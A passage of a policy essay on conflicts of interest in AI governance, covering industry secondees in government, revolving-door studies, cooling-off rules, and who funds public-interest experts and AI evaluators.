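Shares were the main legal obstacle. Technology companies pay people partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that arrive in instalments, or "vest", as long as the person stays employed. US criminal law forbids outside pay for government work, so OPM asked the Justice Department whether the managers' existing awards could keep vesting. The department concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that they generally could. Its lawyers looked for "an intentional, direct link" between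 the payment and the government job. They saw none if the company had made the award earlier, under its normal pay policy, and treated people on other kinds of leave the same way. They also advised companies to nominate people only after making any discretionary awards.

Suppose a company promised a manager $600,000 of shares in December 2024, vesting quarterly over three years. (The schedule comes from the Justice Department's example, and the amount is invented.) If she spends 2026 in government, four of the twelve instalments vest that year, worth $200,000 at the original price. That is probably more than her government salary. She also starts the year with $400,000 of unvested shares, so a 10 per cent rise in the share price would be worth $40,000 to her.

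Kupor (2026) argued in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that nearly everyone the government would want has such awards, and that making them give up the shares would be "unworkable". He is probably right about recruitment, since even METR struggles to hire and a federal agency pays much less.

The legal advice depends on officials recusing themselves from decisions in which they have an interest. OPM asked the Justice Department to assume that managers would have nothing to do with "any matter affecting their origin company", and said the managers would work on separate technology projects rather than in policymaking posts. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in his day. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked why the government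 was replacing technologists it had pushed out with people "who may still be beholden to an outside employer".

Recusal works better for contracts than for safety norms. A manager on leave from OpenAI can easily stay out of a decision about buying ChatGPT, but a testing rule for every frontier developer affects OpenAI too. Strict recusal would keep her away from the subject she knows best, and loose recusal would let her help write a rule for her own employer. OPM addresses this by keeping managers out of policy work, but a technical project can also settle policy, as when the team building a chatbot test for an agency decides how many prompts the test should use.

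### Executives in the Army Reserve

The US Army's Detachment 201 recruits technology executives as part-time senior advisers. It isn't quite a secondment, because they keep their company jobs while they serve. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels. The pay was roughly $10,000 a year, according to *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). The pay is unlikely to have attracted Palantir's Shyam Sankar, who had sold $367.9 million of company stock the year before and pledged to give his Army pay to charity.

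At first the Army did not require the four to stay out of their companies' business with the Pentagon, though it said they would not make purchasing decisions. OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the ceremony. Nearly all of the almost two dozen officials and analysts interviewed for that article criticised how the Army had handled the launch but strongly supported bringing in technical talent.

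The terms were stricter when three more executives joined in June 2026. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports mandatory recusal, confidential financial disclosure, annual ethics training, a legal review of each task and a ban on helping to choose suppliers. The Army's technology chief, Alex Miller, said that Sankar could not work on any AI programme as a reservist but had been very helpful on managing talent. Keeping the technology chief of an AI company off AI work protects the Army from a conflict of interest but wastes much of what he knows.

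### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, some secondees worked directly on AI policy. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy whose donors include the foundation of Oracle founder Larry Ellison, paid for its adviser Tom Westgarth to work at DSIT from November 2024, according to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*. According to his LinkedIn page, he advised on how to deliver the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The AI company Faculty sent someone to DSIT for four months and has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million. Both contracts came from other departments, and nothing connects the secondee to either contract.

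The headline refers to Laura Gilbert, who had led the government's AI team. She left, returned for four months on secondment, and then became the institute's head of AI. openDemocracy saw a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying old colleagues. Gilbert said she had come back to hand over to her replacement, which is ordinary. The government told openDemocracy that it made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise and that its usual ethics rules applied to secondees.

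Outsiders can't easily check which organisations have lent staff. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Anna Turley refused to list those that had done so since July 2024. She said the government collects the names where it can, but the numbers are so small that publication could identify individuals (Turley, 2026, *Cabinet Office*).

The UK AI Security Institute relies more on hiring than on secondments. The institute says its technology chief, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and that its chief scientist and one of its research directors have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. In a 2024 agreement, the British and American institutes planned to explore staff exchanges, which would spread testing skills without involving a company.

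The EU has a permanent system for this kind of exchange. Its AI Office, like any Commission department, can use seconded national experts. They normally come from public administrations, which keep paying their salaries, and can serve for up to four years in total. They assist Commission officials and can't commit the Commission to anything on their own. Recruiting from public administrations avoids most commercial conflicts of interest, but an NGO's specialist would not normally qualify, and governments that are short of AI experts have few to lend.

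### Accountants at the Treasury

Secondees who return to their employers caused an argument in Britain in April 2013, when the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, reported on the four largest accountancy firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC. The firms had lent staff to the Treasury to advise on new tax laws while also selling advice on paying less tax. One of the committee's examples was the patent box, a lower tax rate on profits from patents. A KPMG secondee worked on it, and the firm's marketing material about the scheme later mentioned its staff's role.

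The committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, called this a case of "poacher, turned gamekeeper, turned poacher again". The firms replied that their staff only gave technical advice and that ministers decide tax policy. That is true, but a secondee can learn where a law is weak without deciding policy. The committee did not prove that any secondee had planted a loophole, and a company could reasonably want advice from someone who understood a new law.

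The Treasury was short of expertise. The committee found that the four firms had four times as many specialists as the tax authority in transfer pricing, the rules for how companies set prices between their own subsidiaries. Ending the secondments would have deprived officials of knowledge while barely reducing what the firms knew. A developer's employee who helped a government design its evaluations would be in much the same position as the KPMG secondee, and could return to the developer knowing which failures the tests were unlikely to catch.

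### What career moves in finance show

Nobody seems to have measured how secondments affect AI rules. The closest figures come from research on the "revolving door", in which people move permanently between regulators and the firms they regulate.

In a 2014 study, the economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators through CVs posted online. If regulators go easy on banks in return for jobs, more of them should leave for the industry when enforcement is weak. If banks hire them for their knowledge of the rules, more should leave when enforcement is intense and that knowledge is valuable. The researchers found more departures in periods of intense enforcement, which fits the idea that banks hire regulators for their knowledge. But they compared states and periods, so individual regulators could still have traded leniency for jobs. Regulators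 who profit from knowing complicated rules also have a reason to make them complicated.

Ed deHaan and co-authors (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil suits over misleading accounts from 1990 to 2007. They measured toughness by how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher, perhaps because winning cases made them more attractive to those firms. But the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

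Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017) studied American financial firms that hired people from their regulators. Share prices rose on average when a firm announced such a hire, and measures of the firm's risk fell over the following quarters. A firm that hired a regulator for protection would probably have taken more risk, so it seems more likely that these firms wanted someone who knew how to manage risk. They may also have decided to be more careful first and hired accordingly.

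Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found evidence of favouritism among US patent examiners, who granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Those patents were also of lower quality. Examiners decide many small cases with little publicity, whereas SEC lawyers argue a few in open court, where prospective employers can see a poor performance. Drafting a technical standard seems closer to the examiners' work, because few outsiders would notice one weak clause.

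### How far permanent moves resemble secondments

The encouraging results in finance depend partly on regulators having many possible employers. An SEC lawyer can impress several law firms by winning a case against one of them. A secondee already has an employer to return to and may still own its shares, so they have less reason to demonstrate their skill and more reason to avoid antagonizing that employer. This loyalty is also easier for the host to see and plan around.

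Secondments are also shorter, so a company's employee has less time to acquire the professional identity that seemed to protect supervisors in the Dutch survey. The studies mostly follow people who leave a regulator, whereas a company secondee joins one from the industry and then goes back. The studies are therefore good evidence against assuming that anyone who changes sides is corrupt, but weak evidence that secondments are safe.

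### Recusal, cooling-off and disclosure

Recusal and task reviews apply during the secondment, and cooling-off rules apply afterwards. US law permanently bars former officials from representing others before the government on a specific case or contract they worked on, and it bars many senior officials from contacting their old agency on anyone else's behalf for a year. These rules mostly leave people free to give advice behind the scenes, and the permanent bar generally doesn't cover work on rules that apply to a whole industry. A Tech Force manager who had helped design a test for all AI models could probably advise her company on how to pass it as soon as she returned.

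British ministers face a similar limit. The official watchdog's standard condition bans them from lobbying the government for two years after they leave office. The former prime minister Rishi Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025, and his ban ended in July 2026. The watchdog noted that he had met the company once in office, at a roundtable, and found no suggestion that he had made decisions with the job in mind (UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*).

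Some evidence suggests that cooling-off rules affect behaviour. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied US federal payrolls and found salaries bunched just below the threshold for the one-year restriction. Some officials evidently gave up pay to stay free to move, so the rule matters to them, but they can avoid it. A long cooling-off period would defeat the purpose of a secondment, because secondees are supposed to return to their old jobs. A narrower ban might work better. The Treasury could have let KPMG's secondee return to ordinary tax work but barred them from advising clients on the patent box for two years. The firm would have lost little, unless it had lent the secondee to help it give that advice.

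Evidence that recusal works is harder to find, partly because the records are confidential. The US Army's officers disclose their finances to the Army but not to the public, so outsiders must trust its lawyers. Publishing each secondee's employer, host team, dates and recusals would let an NGO notice that someone from a developer was working on a testing rule. Turley's privacy objection is weaker for senior people. The Army announces the names and employers of its technology executives, which is how reporters knew which contracts to ask about.

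## Funded experts and who pays them

An expert on secondment still relies on her employer for promotion. A public-interest group that wants an expert without that tie can hire one itself, with money from a government, a foundation or the companies whose conduct is under discussion. The payer's influence depends partly on who chooses the expert. A phone company that has to reimburse a consumer group for its statistician after a hearing has no say in whom the group hires, whereas a company that makes a voluntary grant chooses the recipient and can decline to renew the grant.

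### The Federal Trade Commission's experiment

In 1975 Congress authorised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to pay the legal fees, expert witness fees and other costs of groups that took part in its rulemakings. A group qualified if the FTC needed to hear its side to reach a fair decision, nobody else would represent that side adequately, and the group could not afford to take part.

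Boyer, in *Funding Public Participation in Agency Proceedings*, evaluated the first four years of the FTC's funding. By January 1979 the FTC had authorised about $1.8 million for 17 rulemakings, on subjects such as funerals, hearing aids and advertising to children. The funded groups' lawyers were often more experienced than the FTC's own, and they asked witnesses questions that its staff had missed. In the funeral and hearing-aid cases, new FTC staff took over after the hearings and recommended much weaker rules. The funded groups had stayed on and already knew the record, which a newcomer could hardly have mastered by then. Boyer could not establish whether any of this changed the final rules, because he had no objective measure of a participant's influence.

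Business groups and their allies in Congress complained that a few organisations got most of the money, and eight groups did receive about 65 per cent of it. The FTC preferred applicants with relevant expertise, and the easiest way to show expertise was to have taken part before. Groups that applied in three or more cases had 35 of their 42 applications approved. The FTC may not have had many alternatives. Boyer cites estimates that the country had fewer than a hundred consumer advocacy groups. Two regular recipients told him they would not take part again because the work disrupted their normal operations and fundraising.

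The critics also accused the FTC of paying people to agree with it. All nine experts in Boyer's survey who said a consumer group had paid them supported the proposed rule. But so did 45 of the 48 who said the FTC had paid them, so the agency was recruiting more supporters than the groups were. Funded groups also disagreed with one another. In a case about lifting bans on advertising eyeglass prices, a San Francisco group reported that Arizona already allowed such advertising and had almost none. It warned that the rule might be worse than doing nothing, and two other funded groups attacked its research.

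A newspaper columnist called the programme a "slush fund". Reason's *Kept Critics* (1981) objected that it had become law without hearings or floor debates, because a committee had added it to the bill at the last stage. In 1980 Congress capped payments to each group at $75,000 per rulemaking and $50,000 per year, and reserved a quarter of the money for small businesses. According to Tobias's *Great Expectations and Mismatched Compensation*, the FTC then stopped asking for money. Fourteen federal agencies had tried paying participants, and by 1982 nearly all had stopped. Tobias blames the political climate and doubts about the agencies' legal authority, which grew when an appeals court ruled in 1981 that the Food and Drug Administration had no authority to make such payments.

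Poor administration doesn't seem to have been the reason. In 1979 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, judged that the FTC was running the programme faithfully and efficiently, and recommended that it keep most of its practices. But the design had a weakness, because the agency that wrote the draft rule also chose which outsiders to fund. The FTC had also never settled whether it wanted experts or representatives. Boyer thought that any limit on repeat recipients would bring in more ordinary citizens but make advocacy less effective.

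### A cost claim in California

Some regulators make the companies they regulate reimburse outside groups for lawyers and experts. The best-known scheme of this kind, called intervenor compensation, is run by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates electricity, gas and phone companies. A group that could not otherwise afford to take part chooses and pays its own lawyers and experts, then claims the cost afterwards. It gets the money back only for work that made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. The companies pay directly or through a common fund, and recover the cost from their customers.

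The work can be quite technical. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, filed a claim in October 2025 for its part in a case about keeping phone networks running during power cuts and disasters, which had been open for seven years, as the CPUC noted. The dates of another claim, in a CPUC (2026) decision, show how long payment can take:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Deadline for giving notice of a claim | 15 October 2021 |
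| Final decision in the case | 22 December 2025 |
| Group files its claim, on the last of the 60 days allowed | 20 February 2026 |
| Commission decides the claim | 18 August 2026 |
| Payment due | About 30 days later |

Suppose the group had hired a lawyer for 120 hours at $400 and a statistician for 100 hours at $300. It also spent ten of the lawyer's hours on the claim itself, which the commission pays at half rate. (These amounts are invented.) The claim is

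$$120 \times 400 + 100 \times 300 + 10 \times 200 = \$80{,}000.$$

The commission decides that the group's work on one issue contributed nothing, and removes 30 of the lawyer's hours and 20 of the statistician's. That cuts the award by $18,000, to $62,000. Interest at 4 per cent a year, counted from the 75th day after filing, adds about $900. The group has waited nearly five years for the money it spent at the start.

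Even so, the scheme makes it much easier to take part. In Wagner's account of information capture, a group drops out when a good comment costs more than the group can expect to gain from it. If this group thought it had a 70 per cent chance of such an award, its expected cost would fall from $80,000 to about $36,600. But it would still need the $80,000 up front, which rules out many small organisations.

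The commission is often slow to decide claims. The law gives it 75 days, and the claim above took 179. CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) lists a claim for $403,164 that was still with staff in August 2026, almost 20 months after the group filed it. In 2013 California's state auditor found that the commission generally followed the law in making awards but had administrative weaknesses.

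Most of the money can also go to a few groups, as it did at the FTC. California has a separate scheme that pays groups for intervening in insurance rate filings. Consumer Watchdog received $1.43 million in 2025, nearly all the money awarded under the scheme that year (Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026)). The insurance commissioner has proposed changes to spread the money more widely.

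California's test also affects what groups argue, because a group that expects payment only for contributions the regulator recognises has a reason to choose points the regulator is likely to accept. In the chatbot example, the statistician would probably recover her fees for showing that 100 prompts are too few, but might not for arguing that a 2 per cent rate of harmful answers is too high.

Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC, uses a less strict test. A group can recover its costs if it represents subscribers, takes part responsibly and helps the regulator understand the issues better, even if it loses the argument. The phone companies pay, and larger ones generally pay more. Under that test the statistician could argue both points. I expect the difference to matter most for political objections, but nobody seems to have compared what groups argue under the two systems, or measured how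 much either system changes decisions.

 Both schemes also need a regulator with the power to send companies a bill, which a standards committee such as JTC 21 doesn't have.

### Permanent bodies in Australia and the EU

The Australian government funds a permanent organisation, the Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN), instead of individual cases. It does this under its telecoms law and recovers the money through charges on phone and internet carriers. ACCAN's members include consumer and disability groups, and it hires its own policy staff and commissions research. Because the money comes in advance, its staff can start work before a regulator publishes a draft. In the US, most of the industry's contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency took place at that stage. Although the carriers can't cut off ACCAN's funding, the government negotiates its contract and can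 end it.

The EU's grants for standards work are similar, except that taxpayers provide the money. The consumer body ANEC, the environmental coalition ECOS and the union confederation ETUC receive annual grants and choose their own experts. *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), a European Commission report from a working group that ECOS led, makes the case for these grants. A company can treat a standards expert as an investment, because a favourable standard helps it sell products, but a consumer group has nothing to sell and can take part only if someone funds it. ECOS depends on such funding, but the argument is sound.

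The report also explains why the grants achieve less than they might. The recognised bodies have a right to join any CEN or CENELEC committee, but each ISO or IEC committee votes on whether to admit them, and some have rejected ECOS and ETUC. In June 2023 about 34 per cent of CEN's standards and 74 per cent of CENELEC's had started as ISO or IEC texts. An EU-funded expert on a European committee may therefore arrive after the international members have agreed on the text.

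The EU also pays individuals through StandICT.eu, which gives small grants to standards experts. StandICT.eu publishes reports on what its experts have done, such as *Following the Fellows*. These are useful as a record, but the programme is presenting its own successes.

### ANEC's task force

ANEC's EU grant isn't only for AI, so ANEC also sought money from foundations. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from several foundations, had already paid for the expert who represented ANEC when JTC 21 began its work, according to the Fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC*.

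In February 2025 ANEC used the fund's money to set up a task force of nine consumer experts from Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. They met in Brussels that April for training and spoke to officials from the Commission's AI Office. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC launches AI Taskforce* says the aim was to prepare them for the national committees that shadow JTC 21 and have them help draft comments for use there. ANEC also ran a training session on fundamental rights in October 2025. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* says that project included a checklist for civil society groups to use when commenting on draft standards.

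Working through national committees makes sense because only the national bodies vote. The eight countries have about 38 per cent of the population of CEN's 34 members, and a standard needs the support of countries with 65 per cent, so the eight national bodies could block a standard if they all voted no. The nine people are unlikely to bring this about, since each would have to persuade a committee in which industry usually has far more members, but the possibility shows that ANEC has put them in useful places.

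ANEC has not identified any change to a standard that resulted from the task force. CEN-CENELEC reports that ANEC's experts argued for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability in EN 18286, but doesn't name a clause they changed. The committee's confidentiality rules may be part of the reason. CEN has to decide on every comment from an enquiry, so the evidence probably exists, and ANEC could ask to publish its own comments with the decisions on them.

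The European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations* lists ANEC's renewed grant as €118,800 for two years. That is €59,400 a year, about two-thirds of the €90,000 that one specialist might cost. The grant will also pay for AI technologists to comment on drafts. The fund renewed 14 of the 24 grantees that applied, so ANEC has some reason to stay close to the fund's priorities. No single foundation sets those priorities, though, because the money is pooled.

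### Corporate grants and matching comments

Companies also give money to non-profits, and a regulator reading a non-profit's comment may not know about the funding. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched the tax records of large American companies' foundations with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Their sample had 892 companies and 11,002 non-profits that received a grant from at least one corporate foundation and commented at least once.

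A non-profit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company had given it money in the previous year. If, hypothetically, one in 1,000 pairs of companies and non-profits normally commented on the same rule in a year, a recent grant would raise that to about 1.8 in 1,000. Some companies and non-profits always care about the same subjects, so the researchers compared each pair with itself in years without a recent grant.

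The researchers then found that comments from recent recipients were closer in wording to the donor's comment than comments from other non-profits were, and that this was not because donors and recipients were using the same words to disagree. When a recent recipient had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the donor's comment too. As with the Volcker rule, similarity in the discussion is weaker evidence of influence than a change in the binding text.

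Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Non-profits may change their comments to please donors, or companies may fund non-profits that already agree with them and couldn't otherwise afford to comment. The five-part test for capture can't detect the funding of like-minded groups, but such funding would still mislead the regulator into thinking that an independent group had decided by itself that the rule mattered.

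The study probably misses some of the activity because it covers only grants from corporate foundations. Companies can also give directly, which leaves less of a public record. Most of the foundation giving had no visible link to rulemaking. The average company's foundation gave $9 million a year, and about $700,000 of that went to non-profits that commented on the same rules as the company.

### Who paid for the BPA studies

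Funding can affect research as well as advocacy. In 2005 the biologists Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes reviewed 115 animal studies of low doses of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical that can mimic oestrogen and is found in some plastics and can linings. Of the 104 government-funded studies, 94 found a significant effect. None of the 11 industry-funded studies did.

If industry's studies had been as likely as the others to find an effect, the chance of eleven blanks in a row would be

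$$\left(\frac{10}{104}\right)^{11} < 10^{-11},$$

or less than one in a hundred billion. Luck can't explain it, but fraud isn't the only alternative. Vom Saal and Hughes pointed out that some of the studies that found nothing had used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen. A laboratory could report such an experiment quite honestly, and it would still be unlikely to find a problem.

The comparison has limits. Vom Saal had done some of the research that found effects, and a significant effect on an animal's body isn't always harmful. Journals may also have been more willing to publish government-funded studies that found something. Later evidence was mixed. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration reported that its own large study had found little effect at low doses, but in 2023 the EU's food safety authority cut its estimate of a safe daily intake by a factor of 20,000.

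People who test AI models make similar choices. Someone who tests a chatbot with prompts it handles well, or gives an agent too little time to finish a task, can truthfully report that nothing dangerous happened. Nobody appears to have compared the results of AI safety evaluations by funding source, as vom Saal and Hughes did for studies of BPA.

### Grants from AI developers

AI developers fund a lot of outside research. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several foundations announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. That December, OpenAI offered another $10 million in grants to academics, non-profits and individuals for research on controlling systems more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team behind those grants five months later, so a researcher who had planned a career around them would have had to find other funding.

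The largest programme for non-profits has little to do with safety research. In late 2025 OpenAI's foundation awarded about $40 million to some 200 American community organisations, with few conditions on how they spent it. The average grant was around $200,000, which could be a large part of a small group's budget. Few of these organisations are likely to comment on technical rules, but if a legislature considers a bill on chatbots, some may be the local groups it hears from.

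University researchers depend on technology companies for funding too. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer science professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The paper compares this with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. It doesn't measure the effects of the funding, and many professors with such grants criticise the companies.

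Researchers could repeat the *Hall of Mirrors* study for AI by matching the commenters in Tran and colleagues' study to developers' published grants. This would miss unpublished grants, which are the ones a company would most want to hide.

### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators differ in whether they take developers' money. METR accepts free use of developers' models but no payment. It is funded by donors, and raised about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic scheme. The OpenAI credits that METR's investigators used on the Hugging Face incident were worth about 5 per cent of METR's 2025 budget. Irregular, a security company, tests models commercially for developers including OpenAI and Anthropic.

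In November 2024, Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI did not make this public until December, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and no evidence emerged that it had done so. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted that it should have pushed harder for openness.

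One argument for taking developers' money is that few others will pay. The American government stopped paying for participation in the early 1980s, foundations support a few specialists, and ordinary consumer groups can't afford a serious evaluation. Developers profit from the models, so it is reasonable to argue that they should pay to have them checked, just as California utilities pay for their critics. An evaluator that refuses the money still isn't fully independent, since it needs the developer's cooperation to see an unreleased model.

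An experiment in India suggests that the way testers are paid matters a great deal. Factories in Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some readings checked. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the checks.

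A similar scheme for AI would collect fees from developers and let a public body assign the evaluators. It would be harder to run than pollution audits because there are few frontier developers and few qualified testers, while there are many polluting factories and many people who can measure smoke. An evaluator assigned to OpenAI this year might hope to work there next year. The scheme would still prevent developers from dropping testers whose reports they disliked.

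### Independence, scale and speed

| Scheme | Who pays | Who chooses the expert | Scale | When the money comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC programme | Taxpayers | The group, if the FTC approved its application | $1.8 million in four years | After approval in each case |
| California's cost awards | Utilities and their customers | The group | Up to several hundred thousand dollars a claim | Months or years after the work |
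| Canada's cost awards | Phone companies | The group | Varies by case | After the work |
| ACCAN | Carriers, through the government | ACCAN | A permanent staff | In advance |
| EU standards grants | Taxpayers | The recognised body | €1.37 million a year for ANEC | In advance |
| ANEC's task force | Foundations | ANEC | €118,800 over two years | In advance |
| Corporate grants | The company | The company chooses the group | $9 million a year from the average large firm's foundation | When the company likes |
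| Free model access | The developer | The evaluator, if the developer agrees | $400,000 for one METR investigation | When the developer likes |

Cost awards protect a group best from the companies, which have to pay regardless of its arguments. The group depends on the regulator instead, which matters less if someone else wrote the draft it is criticizing. Permanent bodies get their money early enough to influence a first draft, but a government can punish them when their funding is up for renewal. Corporate money can arrive fastest and in the largest amounts, but the company has the most control over it.

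The NGO that objects to the chatbot standard may not find independent funding in time, because a national enquiry can close within six weeks. No regulator will refund its costs, and a foundation would probably take longer than six weeks to approve a grant. A developer could pay within days, but it would be funding comments on a rule that binds it. The NGO's best chance is to ask an organisation like ANEC, which already has an expert on the committee, to propose the amendment.
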